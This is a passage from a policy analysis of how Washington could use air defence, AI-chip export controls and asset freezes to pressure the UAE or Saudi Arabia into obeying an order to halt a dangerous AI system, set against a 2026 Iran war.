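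American officials have kept their public assurances vague during the war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on September 23 that the United States would honour its defence commitments to Saudi Arabia, but he did not specify the scope of any military action (Malvisi, 2026, *What Washington’s defense pledge to Saudi Arabia means as Houthi attacks intensify*). On November 1 a reporter asked him what guarantees Saudi Arabia, the UAE and their neighbours would have if American strikes on Iran resumed. Rubio described the air defence and protection of shipping that US forces were already providing, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. He said that joining Saudi strikes on the Houthis was the president's decision.

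### The war as a test

The Emirati defence ministry published unusually detailed figures for the first five days. The Media Line's *UAE Tallies 189 Ballistic Missiles and 941 Drones Since Iran’s Retaliation Began* gives the totals up to March 4:

| Weapon | Detected | Shot down | Landed in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 189 | 175 | 1 |
| Cruise missiles | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Drones | 941 | 876 | 65 |

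The remaining 13 ballistic missiles fell into the sea. The defences therefore stopped about 93 per cent of both the ballistic missiles and the drones. The attacks killed three people and injured 78. These are a wartime government's own figures, but they are good evidence that the defences worked. They don't show how well the UAE would have managed without American forces, because they don't separate Emirati interceptions from American ones.

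By March 29 Emirati air defences had engaged 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones since the start of the war, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026). Roughly half had come in the first five days. The attacks then became less regular, but Iran fired another 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and four drones on May 4, and residents of Dubai and Sharjah received a missile alert as late as August 18, according to The National's *UAE air defence systems respond to missile threat* (2026).

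Iranian strikes also hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Data centres are large and cannot be moved, and a defence that stops 93 per cent of drones still let 65 through in five days. According to the press round-up *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened in late November to attack American-owned data centres in the region if the United States struck Iran again. American air defence in the Emirates therefore protects American computing equipment as well as Emirati cities.

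The UAE had lobbied Washington against starting the war, but after taking the worst of Iran's drone attacks, it carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran in coordination with the United States and Israel. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes how the UAE then gained easier access to chips. An American official told the Journal that the UAE's fighting had shown the White House it was a reliable ally.

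Saudi Arabia's worst losses have come from Yemen. The civil war there, in which the kingdom backs the government against the Houthis, resumed in July. The Houthis then attacked Saudi oil facilities, tankers and airports, and captured Yemen's Red Sea coast. Their strike on Riyadh's airport on October 10 wounded about 300 people. According to Geo News' *'Swift response': Houthis threaten US interests across region* (2026), Saudi officials asked for urgent American help, and Trump, who had reportedly turned down earlier requests, said he would look at joining Saudi strikes.

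The administration had reasons to hesitate. It had its own ceasefire with the Houthis, who were attacking only Saudi ships in the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. It also faced midterm elections after the Iran war had raised oil prices. Karen Young of the Middle East Institute told Bloomberg that "the Saudis are very much on their own". That exaggerates, given American intelligence and refuelling, but Riyadh did not get the military action it had asked its main protector to take.

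The war had no settlement in sight in early December. On December 4 Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were met, while Trump maintained that he no longer needed a deal, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. A US naval blockade had turned back 163 vessels travelling to or from Iran. British maritime authorities had counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes on Iran once it had a new government. The same day, *Live updates*, by Pavithran, Menon and Lacsina, reported that Saudi Arabia had intercepted a Houthi missile aimed at Riyadh.

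### Protection or exposure

One reading of the war is that it has raised L by showing that neither state can defend itself without American arms. The UAE survived more than 400 ballistic missiles with little loss of life, largely because it had spent years buying American defences. Saudi Arabia, despite also spending heavily, could not protect its capital's airport. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *Saudi Arabia spends billions on its military* gave a shortage of interceptors as one reason, along with geography and changing Houthi tactics.

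A competing view is that the Gulf states were attacked because of their ties to the United States. Semafor's *Gulf’s US security ties an increasing liability* (2026) argued two weeks into the war that American bases, arms purchases and defence agreements had harmed the Gulf states more than they had protected them, because Iran chose its targets based on those links. Iran's later conduct fits this argument. Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) reported that in July, after US forces had held their fire for two nights, Iran announced that it had halted its attacks on American allies in the region. Reuters reported that in August Iranian officials warned Gulf states that Tehran could strike their oil, power and water facilities if they helped with further American attacks.

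If American protection also attracts missiles, losing it would spare the host some attacks, so L is smaller than it looks. But a government could take this possibility seriously and still need American help now, because sending the Americans away would not make it safe immediately and Iran might see a chance to press harder.

The two readings also fit the UAE and Saudi Arabia differently. By bombing Iran, the UAE gave Tehran a reason to attack it that would remain even if every American left. Abu Dhabi could have distanced itself from Washington more easily in March than it can now. Saudi Arabia has kept more room for manoeuvre with Iran. *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security* (Hellyer, 2026) notes that the kingdom sent an official delegation to the July funeral of Ali Khamenei, the Iranian supreme leader killed in an American-Israeli strike, and that the UAE did not.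 But Saudi Arabia's fight with the Houthis is more than a decade old and has its own causes, so expelling American forces would not end it.

The Emirati experience therefore mainly shows the value of American protection to a state that fights alongside the United States, while the Saudi experience mainly shows its limits. Saudi rulers have more reason than Emirati rulers to think that obeying the United States might not bring help when they need it.

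### What other partners could replace

On August 7 Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan signed the Mecca Joint Defence Agreement, which treats an attack on one as an attack on all. Its wording is stronger than that of any public US promise to Saudi Arabia or the UAE. The UAE is not a member of the agreement.

The signatories have begun to act on the pact. In early October they agreed to implement it and deploy forces rapidly, according to The New Indian Express' *Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkiye move to deploy forces in Gulf country* (2026). Pakistan's military confirmed a deployment to the kingdom that week. On November 29 it announced that it was sending troops but did not disclose their number, tasks or arrival date, according to The Straits Times' *Pakistan sends troops to bolster Saudi defences as Houthi attacks intensify*. It is unclear whether these are the same soldiers. Pakistan has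 kept troops in Saudi Arabia since the early 1980s to train and advise local forces, so some of this help is not new.

Egypt, which is outside the pact, promised military support in October. A regional official said Egypt would send air defence systems and aircraft to help shoot down missiles and drones, but would not send ground troops to Yemen. In early December Saudi Arabia signed a further defence agreement with Qatar.

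The pact's members have interpreted their duties narrowly. Turkey has ruled out joining offensive operations, and both Turkey and Pakistan have indicated that they will send only defensive help. Neither has gone to war with the Houthis, despite months of Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia. The pact's wording on collective defence is strong, but so far it has produced much the same defensive help and reluctance to fight as the vaguer American promises.

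Defensive help from other countries could still replace part of what the United States provides. Pakistani soldiers can guard sites and operate equipment, and Egyptian batteries and aircraft can cover some gaps against drones and slower missiles. None of these countries can match American satellites and long-range tracking, and none could quickly supply interceptors for the kingdom's Patriot and THAAD batteries. Outlook India similarly concludes that the pact adds to American protection without replacing it.

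Washington would also have some influence over the substitutes for American protection. All three signatories have important relationships with the United States. Egypt, Turkey and Pakistan operate American weapons, and US law requires buyers to get American consent before passing them on. If the United States were trying to isolate Riyadh over a halt order, it could refuse that consent or put pressure on the countries offering help.

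The pact therefore reduces Saudi Arabia's L a little today and may reduce it more over several years. It would help least if American warning stopped suddenly, and most against gradual pressure, such as delayed spare parts or a suspended sale, because Riyadh would have time to make other arrangements. The UAE, by contrast, left the OPEC oil cartel and cut off trade with Iran to align with US sanctions, so it gained freedom over its oil while tying its security more closely to Washington.

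### Would Washington carry out the threat?

If G42 refused to shut down a model, an American official could tell Sheikh Tahnoun that US crews would stop intercepting missiles over Abu Dhabi, but he would have good reasons to doubt the threat. The same defences protect American troops and civilians, and would protect the data halls that OpenAI and other American companies plan to use. If Washington carried out the threat, an Iranian missile might stop the AI system, but it would have invited an attack on American citizens and on a country that had just fought beside the United States.

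US forces also need a presence around the Gulf to maintain the blockade and protect shipping through Hormuz, and an Emirati government facing such a threat could restrict American use of its bases in return. The United States could lose access to one country without leaving the region, because Bahrain hosts the headquarters of its Fifth Fleet and Qatar hosts Al Udeid air base. But if Washington exposed one host to Iranian missiles over a data centre, the others would have to consider whether they might lose their own protection in a later dispute.

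This reliance could decline. The Financial Times reported in August, according to Hindustan Times, that US officials were reconsidering whether to rebuild some damaged Gulf bases in their previous form, because large fixed sites had proved exposed. With fewer troops in the Gulf, the United States would lose less by withdrawing protection, which would make a threat to do so easier to believe, but it would also have less protection to withdraw.

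In 2021 the United States withdrew Patriot air-defence batteries from Saudi Arabia while the Houthis were still attacking it. Washington was moving scarce equipment elsewhere, not punishing Riyadh for refusing a demand. The precedent makes another withdrawal more believable, but the Saudis also learned from it that they could lose American protection without disobeying.

Smaller threats are more credible because Washington could carry them out without leaving its own forces undefended. Officials could delay interceptor deliveries, withhold spare parts, or stop refuelling Saudi aircraft. Congress could also block a $24.3 billion sale of nearly 50 F-35s to the kingdom, which it was reviewing in October, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Trump says he is going to look at joining Saudi Arabia*, a repost of a CNBC report. But most of these measures would not hurt Saudi Arabia until months after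 the emergency, when both governments might want to repair the relationship.

Delaying interceptors looks like the best of these measures, since the United States would keep munitions it needs. Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that the war was draining American stocks by late August. But the shortage also weakens the threat, because a host may expect late deliveries whatever it does. If Riyadh put the chance of running short of interceptors at 60 per cent after refusing a halt order and 50 per cent after complying, only the ten-point difference would give it a reason to comply.

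With Saudi Arabia, an offer might work better than a threat. It wants more interceptors and American strikes on the Houthis, and as of early November Washington had not agreed to join the strikes. A president who needed a Saudi data centre switched off that night could promise one or both, which would give the kingdom an immediate reason to agree. The UAE needs such an offer less because it already has most of what Washington could promise quickly. To supply more interceptors, American officials would also have to postpone other deliveries, possibly including those to their own forces.

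## Chip supply as leverage

The United States could stop selling AI chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia without exposing American soldiers to Iranian missiles. That makes a chip cut-off a more credible threat than withdrawing air defence, and both states want many more chips than they have. But a cut-off would block only future shipments, and a halt order would apply to chips already delivered.

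### How Washington controls the flow

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers can have advanced American chips. Its authority follows the chip. If a foreign factory makes a controlled chip and another company builds it into a server, the server remains under US rules, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An export licence is permission for a particular sale, and a sale that needs one usually goes through four stages:

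1. The seller applies, telling BIS who will receive the chips, who will use them and for what.
2. BIS consults other departments and then approves the application, refuses it or lets it wait.
3. If BIS approves, it attaches conditions, typically on security and reporting.
4. BIS checks compliance after delivery and can revoke permission for anything that has not yet shipped.

Officials can hold chips back for a long time at the second stage without refusing anyone. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to many countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It would presume approval for sales there unless the buyer had a parent company in China or another embargoed country, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Yet The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026)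 describes American policy before late 2025 as a prohibition on major chip exports to Gulf states.

Washington can also withdraw permission quickly. BIS can revoke a licence for one product or one buyer. Where a standing rule lets a buyer receive chips without a licence, BIS can amend the rule or notify a supplier in writing that certain sales now need one. It can also add a company to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Export rules are exempt from the usual period of public notice and comment. The July 2026 rule on the UAE took effect on July 10, four days before the government's official journal published it, and BIS could presumably reverse it just as fast.

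### From licences to licence-free status

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. Each licence covered enough chips to fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but that people familiar with the deals would not describe the specific conditions.

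G42 and Humain both wanted far more chips than their licences allowed. G42 had sought 100,000 a year. Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 over three years, and its licence covered about 6 per cent of that. Deliveries were also slow. Humain received some chips in December 2025, but by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

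The July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE out of two restricted country groups and into Country Group A:5, which contains close American allies. This would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips throughout the country, because BIS does not enforce it against A:5 members. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved buyers. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list.

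G42 and its computing arm, Core42, are on the list until April 6, 2027, when their approval expires unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to tell the applicant. G42 would therefore need to apply by about March 2 to be sure of an answer before the deadline. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to hold on to the status than to restructure for it.

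Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have the same exemption with no end date. It does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors, so a ministry could not lawfully order chips for G42 after G42's approval lapsed. G42 would not have to return chips it had already received, because the approval covers receiving them. The deadline therefore gives G42 a reason to receive as many chips as it can before April.

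### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the November rule

The July rule did nothing for Saudi Arabia, where Humain still relies on a licence that Washington can revoke for a specific product or user. Park told EnterpriseAM that the licence "may be ephemeral". In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install around 27,000 chips with up to 84 megawatts of capacity. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the first phase was due to start in the last quarter of this year, with large-scale installation to follow from mid-2027. If Washington cut off Humain this winter, most of those chips would probably not have arrived.

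On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a much larger deal with Qatar. It "has agreed to authorize" the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's state AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. QAI's share is almost three times the size of Humain's licence, so Riyadh can see what a Gulf state in good standing might receive, and also that its own priority for chips depends on more than its conduct.

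Four days earlier, another BIS rule had taken effect worldwide. It restored the formal licence requirement for the country groups that include Saudi Arabia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It kept a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for approved buyers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

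| Buyer | Access to AI chips in December 2026 | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | No licence needed, no end date | A new BIS rule or notice |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until April 6, 2027 | Expiry, or an earlier rule or notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI in the UAE | No licence needed, no end date | A new BIS rule or notice |
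| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | Refusal or revocation |
| Other Emirati companies | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | Refusal or revocation |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents under the 2025 licence | Revocation, or refusal of further licences |
| QAI | Up to 100,000 chips that Commerce has agreed to authorise | Refusal or revocation |

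Under the November rule, BIS also claims authority over chips already in place. National Law Review notes that a foreign data centre needs new permission from BIS if it starts using them to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. This applies to G42 too, because its place on the July list does not exempt it from controls on how buyers use the chips.

BIS could in principle write a similar condition for emergencies, so that a buyer that kept a system running after a halt order would breach its licence. The undisclosed terms of the 2025 licences may already include one. Publishing the condition would make the threat of penalties more credible, since Miller's work on nuclear sanctions traces credibility to penalties that Congress wrote down in advance. The November rule does list penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, a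 lower export status and Entity List designations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But evasion there means helping Chinese companies get around the controls. Even a condition written for halt orders would only make refusal unlawful under American rules, and the chips would keep running until someone on site shut them down.

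### What happens to the chips already there

If the United States cut off chip supplies, chips already installed in the Gulf would keep working at first, because a missed delivery would not interrupt their electricity, cooling or software. Disabling them remotely would require a separate technical mechanism.

Suppose a data centre has 35,000 chips, the number in each 2025 licence, and that 9 per cent of them fail each year. The rate is an illustrative assumption, and actual rates depend on the hardware, its age and how hard the operator runs it. Over the first 30 days the site would lose

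35,000 × 0.09 × 30 / 365 ≈ 260 chips

That is about 0.7 per cent of the total. If the true failure rate were three times as high, the site would still have almost 98 per cent of its chips after a month. Operators also keep spares, and a site with 700, or 2 per cent of the total, could replace every failed chip for nearly three months at the lower rate.

The longer-term loss comes mostly from falling behind sites with newer chips. The last column below compares the site with another that also has 35,000 chips, but always the newest, on the further assumption that new chips become 50 per cent more powerful each year.

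| Time since the cut-off | Chips still working | Computing power compared with an up-to-date site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | About 34,990 | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | About 34,740 | 96% |
| 1 year | About 31,850 | 61% |
| 2 years | About 28,980 | 37% |
| 4 years | About 24,000 | 14% |

The comparison overstates the up-to-date site's advantage, since no company replaces all its chips every year. Even so, a cut-off lasting two to four years would be a severe loss for a state that wants to compete with American and Chinese developers. A government that expected the cut-off to end within three months would expect to lose about 2 per cent of its chips by refusing to halt, plus any new deliveries it missed.

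The loss is smaller still for the one system that Washington wants stopped. If the operator moved other work aside, a training run that used 20,000 of the 35,000 chips could continue for almost six years before failures alone left too few. Washington can therefore punish a refusal by cutting off chips, but it cannot force a halt that way. The loss would matter much to the host only if it expected the cut-off to last a year or more.

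War damage could change these figures, because Iranian strikes might destroy more chips in an hour than ordinary failures would in a year. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data and resources held only in one of its damaged Emirati zones, according to EnterpriseAM. A host that had just lost a data hall would need replacements urgently, so control over new deliveries would give Washington much more leverage.

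### Parts, software and staff

Servers also need power supplies, cooling pumps, cables and network equipment, and the site would lose machines faster if it could not replace these parts when they failed. Many are ordinary commercial goods with several suppliers, so a ban on AI chips alone would not cut off their supply. An Entity List designation would restrict more American parts, though the operator could still repair some servers with components from failed ones. Specialised parts that fit only one server design would probably run out first.

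BIS also controls certain software and technology for advanced chips, so a cut-off could include some updates and technical help. Software already on the machines would normally keep working, but the operator would miss security fixes within weeks or months and might later struggle to run new models that need newer software. A training run already under way would not need the updates or help, and its operator might avoid changing software until it finished.

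The departure of the vendors' engineers would have the earliest effect, but its importance would depend on who runs the data hall. If Oracle operates it for OpenAI, Oracle's staff can stop the job before they leave, and Washington wouldn't need to threaten anyone's supply. If G42 runs the machines, its own technicians could keep them going, perhaps with longer interruptions when something unusual failed.

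The UAE is more exposed to a loss of skilled staff than Saudi Arabia is. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. However, many of those educated elsewhere are not American, and Washington has no authority to call them home.

### What a cut-off would cost American companies

A cut-off would also hurt the suppliers. In July, Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that looser controls on the UAE created revenue opportunities for American technology companies. Washington would be taking those opportunities away. The Commerce Department values the 300,000 chips for Qatar at tens of billions of dollars. If that means at least $20 billion, each chip costs at least about $67,000, and cancelling an order for 35,000 would cost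 Nvidia and its partners more than $2.3 billion.

Nvidia could recover much of the lost revenue if other customers were waiting. Its partners plan to install more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, and Qatar could take some of what Humain or G42 had ordered. As other markets in the region grow, carrying out a threat against any one Gulf buyer costs less.

OpenAI, Oracle and other companies building data centres in the Emirates could not move so easily, because they would have planned services around particular buildings. BIS could try to spare them by removing only G42 and Core42 from the July rule, which lists the two Emirati companies separately from the eight American ones. But G42 leads the Abu Dhabi campus that OpenAI is depending on, and an Emirati government under pressure could delay power connections or building work there. In Qatar, a complete cut-off would fall mostly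 on American operators, which are due to receive two-thirds of the chips. The potential harm to American companies reduces q, the chance of punishment for refusing.

### Did the July rule give leverage away?

A Just Security article calls control over computing power potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets and argues that the administration gave it away without obtaining any new security commitments from the UAE. G42 can now buy as many chips as it can pay for and house, without the conditions placed on its earlier shipments. The change also reduced what American officials could see and legally demand.

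The criticism is strongest on supervision. When G42 needed a licence, Washington had to approve the chips before they shipped, and officials could attach new conditions each time. G42 now keeps receiving chips unless Washington intervenes. Licences also required reports, which officials might have used to find the machines running a dangerous system.

But most Emirati companies still need a licence, so the article overstates the change when it says that the administration lifted restrictions on chip exports to the UAE. BIS also kept its legal power to cut off G42's chip supply, and it will have to reconsider the approval soon because of the April deadline. The article warned that limits on Chinese companies' use of Gulf data centres might be gone, but the November rule has since restored some of them.

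Selling more chips arguably also increases American influence, because the software, engineers' skills and business relationships on a large campus come to depend on one supplier. No rival chip yet matches Nvidia's for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and those from the American companies AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals. A larger stock also needs more replacements. At the density of the 2025 licences, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster would hold about 350,000 chips. If 9 per cent failed each year, G42 and its partners would need about 31,500 replacements a year, nearly as many as the whole 2025 licence allowed.

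This lock-in is real, but it would do little to enforce a halt order. A site with 350,000 chips loses the same share of its chips each year as one with 35,000, and it has far more room to keep a single system running by dropping less important work. Lock-in also constrains the seller. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the largest American cloud companies and the Gulf, and gives it as a reason why Washington is unlikely to reverse its cooperation with the region. If he is right, a Gulf ruler has less reason to fear a threat to end that cooperation. Soliman also expects the Gulf to gain autonomy over time by becoming part of America's computing network.

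The July rule therefore probably reduced Washington's leverage, mainly because G42 can now add to its installed chips without Washington controlling how fast. The two 100-megawatt buildings nearing completion in Abu Dhabi could hold about 70,000 chips, twice what the 2025 licence allowed. The rule made less difference to the first days of a crisis, when a threat to cut off chip supply was already weak.

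Saudi Arabia shows the leverage Washington would have kept by continuing to require licences. Humain has few chips in place and needs further permission for nearly all of its planned 600,000, so it could lose a great deal by refusing an order. But Riyadh could also lose those chips after complying, and if it expects to, the threat of withholding them is weaker, as with interceptors. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the 2025 sales to the UAE only after pressing the country over its investment pledges, which suggests that officials are willing to tie chips to other disputes. In November, according to Hancock, turmoil at Nvidia gave lawmakers a new argument for adding chip-control bills to the annual defence act, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass them.

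### Delivery in instalments

Washington would keep more leverage if it released chips in small batches. Stargate UAE might hold 350,000 chips. If suppliers delivered them in ten equal quarterly batches and a halt order came after the third, the host would have 105,000 chips working and 245,000 still to come. After the ninth batch, only a tenth of the order would be outstanding. If suppliers had delivered everything at the start, Washington could withhold only replacements and later generations of chips.

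With instalments, a host expecting 35,000 chips next week would also have something to lose next week, instead of over two to four years. Withholding one batch is a smaller step than ending the relationship, so the host is more likely to believe that Washington would do it. Officials could release the batch once the system had stopped. This would give the host a clear reason to comply and keep the rest of the chips as leverage for later.

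Before releasing each regular delivery of chips, Washington could require a drill in which the operator shut down part of the site on request and let inspectors confirm it. A crisis would then be less likely to begin with an argument about who had authority to enter the building. The drills might do more to secure a prompt halt than the threat to withhold the chips.

A host government that has promised customers a working data centre would not want its schedule to depend on American approval every three months. Emirati leaders were already frustrated by delays before July. Unreliable deliveries would give both states another reason to look at Chinese chips. Washington would also have to deliver on time in ordinary months for either state to recognise a delay in an emergency as pressure.

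Qatar's agreement could work this way if the Commerce Department authorised its chips in stages. QAI's 100,000 chips would come to about 4,000 a month if spread evenly from now to the end of 2028. Saudi Arabia would be the easiest place to start, since Humain must apply for new licences anyway and has received little so far. In the UAE, BIS would first have to end G42's licence-free status or let it lapse in April, and the new schedule would not cover any chips G42 received before then.

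## Investment ties and who they bind

Washington could freeze Gulf money much faster than it could do damage by cutting off chips. An American bank can stop a transfer within hours, and both states keep hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. That money also gives American companies and the president's family something to lose if the relationship breaks down.

### What Washington could reach

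A US Treasury (2026) survey put the American securities held at the end of June 2025 by investors in Saudi Arabia at $361 billion, and those held by investors in the UAE at $333 billion.

| US securities, June 2025 | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $231bn | $215bn |
| Long-term US government bonds | $38bn | $103bn |
| Other long-term debt | $6bn | $15bn |
| Short-term debt | $59bn | $27bn |
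| Total | $333bn | $361bn |

By September 2026 Saudi Arabia held $135.9 billion of US government debt and the UAE $108.1 billion, according to Arab News' *Saudi and UAE holdings of US Treasuries fall in September* (2026).

These figures include private investors and miss some of what the two governments own. The US Treasury's *Preliminary Report on Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities at End-June 2025* (2026) warns that the data may not show the true owner if a fund keeps its American bonds with a custodian in a third country. The survey also leaves out property and most private businesses. AGBI (2025) put the American holdings of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign fund, at roughly half a trillion dollars, which is more than the survey found for the whole country. Officials could quickly freeze an account in the fund's own name in New York, but would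 need longer to find assets it holds through intermediaries.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) reported holding $28.99 billion of American shares at the end of September, 80 per cent of it in SpaceX (Arab News, *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments*, 2026). These shares equal about 3 per cent of the $910 billion in total assets PIF held at the end of 2025 (Saba and Ramadan, *Saudi PIF assets reach $910bln in 2025*). The share filing no longer includes the video game maker Electronic Arts, which PIF bought in a $29 billion deal.

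Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, MGX, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the size of its stakes is unclear. EnterpriseAM reports that Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing names no Gulf shareholder because none owns 5 per cent. Existing investors expect a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, at which a shareholder could own tens of billions of dollars of shares and still hold less than 5 per cent.

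Core42 also has machines in the United States. It is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. US authorities could shut these sites under American law. Core42 would lose customers, but the shutdown wouldn't stop anything in Abu Dhabi.

### Money promised and money spent

The UAE promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. More than a year later, the US-UAE Business Council counted over $100 billion in investments and deals. The National's *US-UAE investment surged in year since Trump visit, report says* (2026) describes these as "announced", while Khaleej Times' *UAE ‘ahead of schedule’ to invest $1.4 trillion in US* (2026) says the UAE "invested" the money. "Announced" is probably right, since the count includes trade deals and projects that will take years to build. Even if the UAE had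 spent all of it, $100 billion would be about 7 per cent of the pledge, which averages $140 billion a year.

Emirati officials claim more. According to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026), Ambassador Al Otaiba put Emirati spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars in October, but his letter did not show how the projects it listed added up to that total. Fitzgerald's *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (2026) reported that a month later the UAE was highlighting $1 trillion of American investments. That figure can't measure progress on the pledge, because Semafor was already reporting more than $1 trillion when the UAE made the pledge.

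Saudi Arabia committed $600 billion to the United States in May 2025 and raised this to nearly $1 trillion in November. Not all of the first figure was investment, because the White House list of deals behind it included American exports, such as $2 billion of engineering and other services for Saudi building projects. In January, analysts cited in Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia’s economic challenges raise doubts about commitments to U.S* (2026) said the kingdom could not afford the larger sum, given low oil prices and its own construction plans. The war has since raised oil prices but also put Saudi exports under attack. There seems to be no public total for what Saudi Arabia has spent.

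Deals by the sovereign funds are a better guide to actual investment. *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* (Martin, 2026) reports that the seven largest Gulf funds put $70 billion into the United States in 2025, more than double the year before. PIF invested the most because of its Electronic Arts deal, and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala came second with $24 billion.

Washington can freeze only money that is already in the United States. Abu Dhabi could withhold the unspent part of its pledge, which gives it leverage over Washington. Riyadh could make the same threat, but it would carry less weight if Washington already doubted that the money would come.

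### How a freeze works

The president would use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A dangerous AI system running in Abu Dhabi would plausibly qualify. He must consult Congress beforehand where possible and report to it afterwards, but doesn't need its approval. Congress can vote to end the emergency, although it would probably need two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

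A freeze can take effect as soon as the president signs the order. Banks, brokers and companies under American jurisdiction must then block the target's property. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell, withdraw or transfer anything, and interest and dividends go into blocked accounts. Americans must also stop doing business with the target, which cuts off most of its dollar payments. Treasury rules extend the freeze to any company in which blocked owners together hold at least half, so an order against G42 would normally also cover Core42. The president can't confiscate the assets under this act unless the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked.

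A freeze on a Gulf central bank's reserves would hurt soonest. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both fix their currencies to the dollar and need accessible dollars to maintain the rate. If traders doubted that either central bank could use its reserves, pressure on its currency could begin the same day. A freeze on a sovereign fund's shares would be less urgent, since the fund may not have planned to sell them for years.

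President Carter first used the act on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants took American hostages in Tehran. He froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets, and releasing the assets became part of the deal that freed the hostages. But the deal took another fourteen months, which would be far too slow for a halt order.

### What happened to Russia's reserves

The United States and its allies also moved fast to freeze Russia's reserves in 2022. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24. Two days later the United States and its allies announced that they would stop the Russian central bank from using its reserves, and on February 28 the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with the bank. President Biden could act under an emergency he had declared the previous April. The allies immobilised about $300 billion, nearly half of Russia's reserves.

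Russia didn't withdraw. Its central bank raised interest rates to 20 per cent and restricted transfers abroad, while oil and gas exports, which the early sanctions largely spared, kept bringing in foreign currency. The rouble collapsed and then recovered within a couple of months. Most of the frozen money was in Europe, and only about $5 billion was in the United States, so Washington could have done little without its allies.

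Washington could do much more alone against the Gulf states than against Russia, because they keep far more of their wealth in America. They would have less income to fall back on than Russia did, at least while the Strait of Hormuz is closed. Shutting down one AI system is also a much smaller concession than abandoning an invasion. The Russian case is therefore better evidence of how quickly a freeze can start than of whether a Gulf state would give in to one.

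### What other investors would make of it

The main financial risk to Washington of freezing Saudi and Emirati assets is that Kuwait, Japan or Norway would wonder whether their own savings were safe, and would buy less American debt or demand higher interest. If the US government had to pay an extra tenth of a percentage point on the $30.1 trillion of debt it had in the market at the end of 2025, the cost would eventually reach about $30 billion a year. The Saudi and Emirati holdings are a smaller risk, because they make up about 2 per cent of all foreign-owned American securities and a freeze would stop the two countries from selling them.

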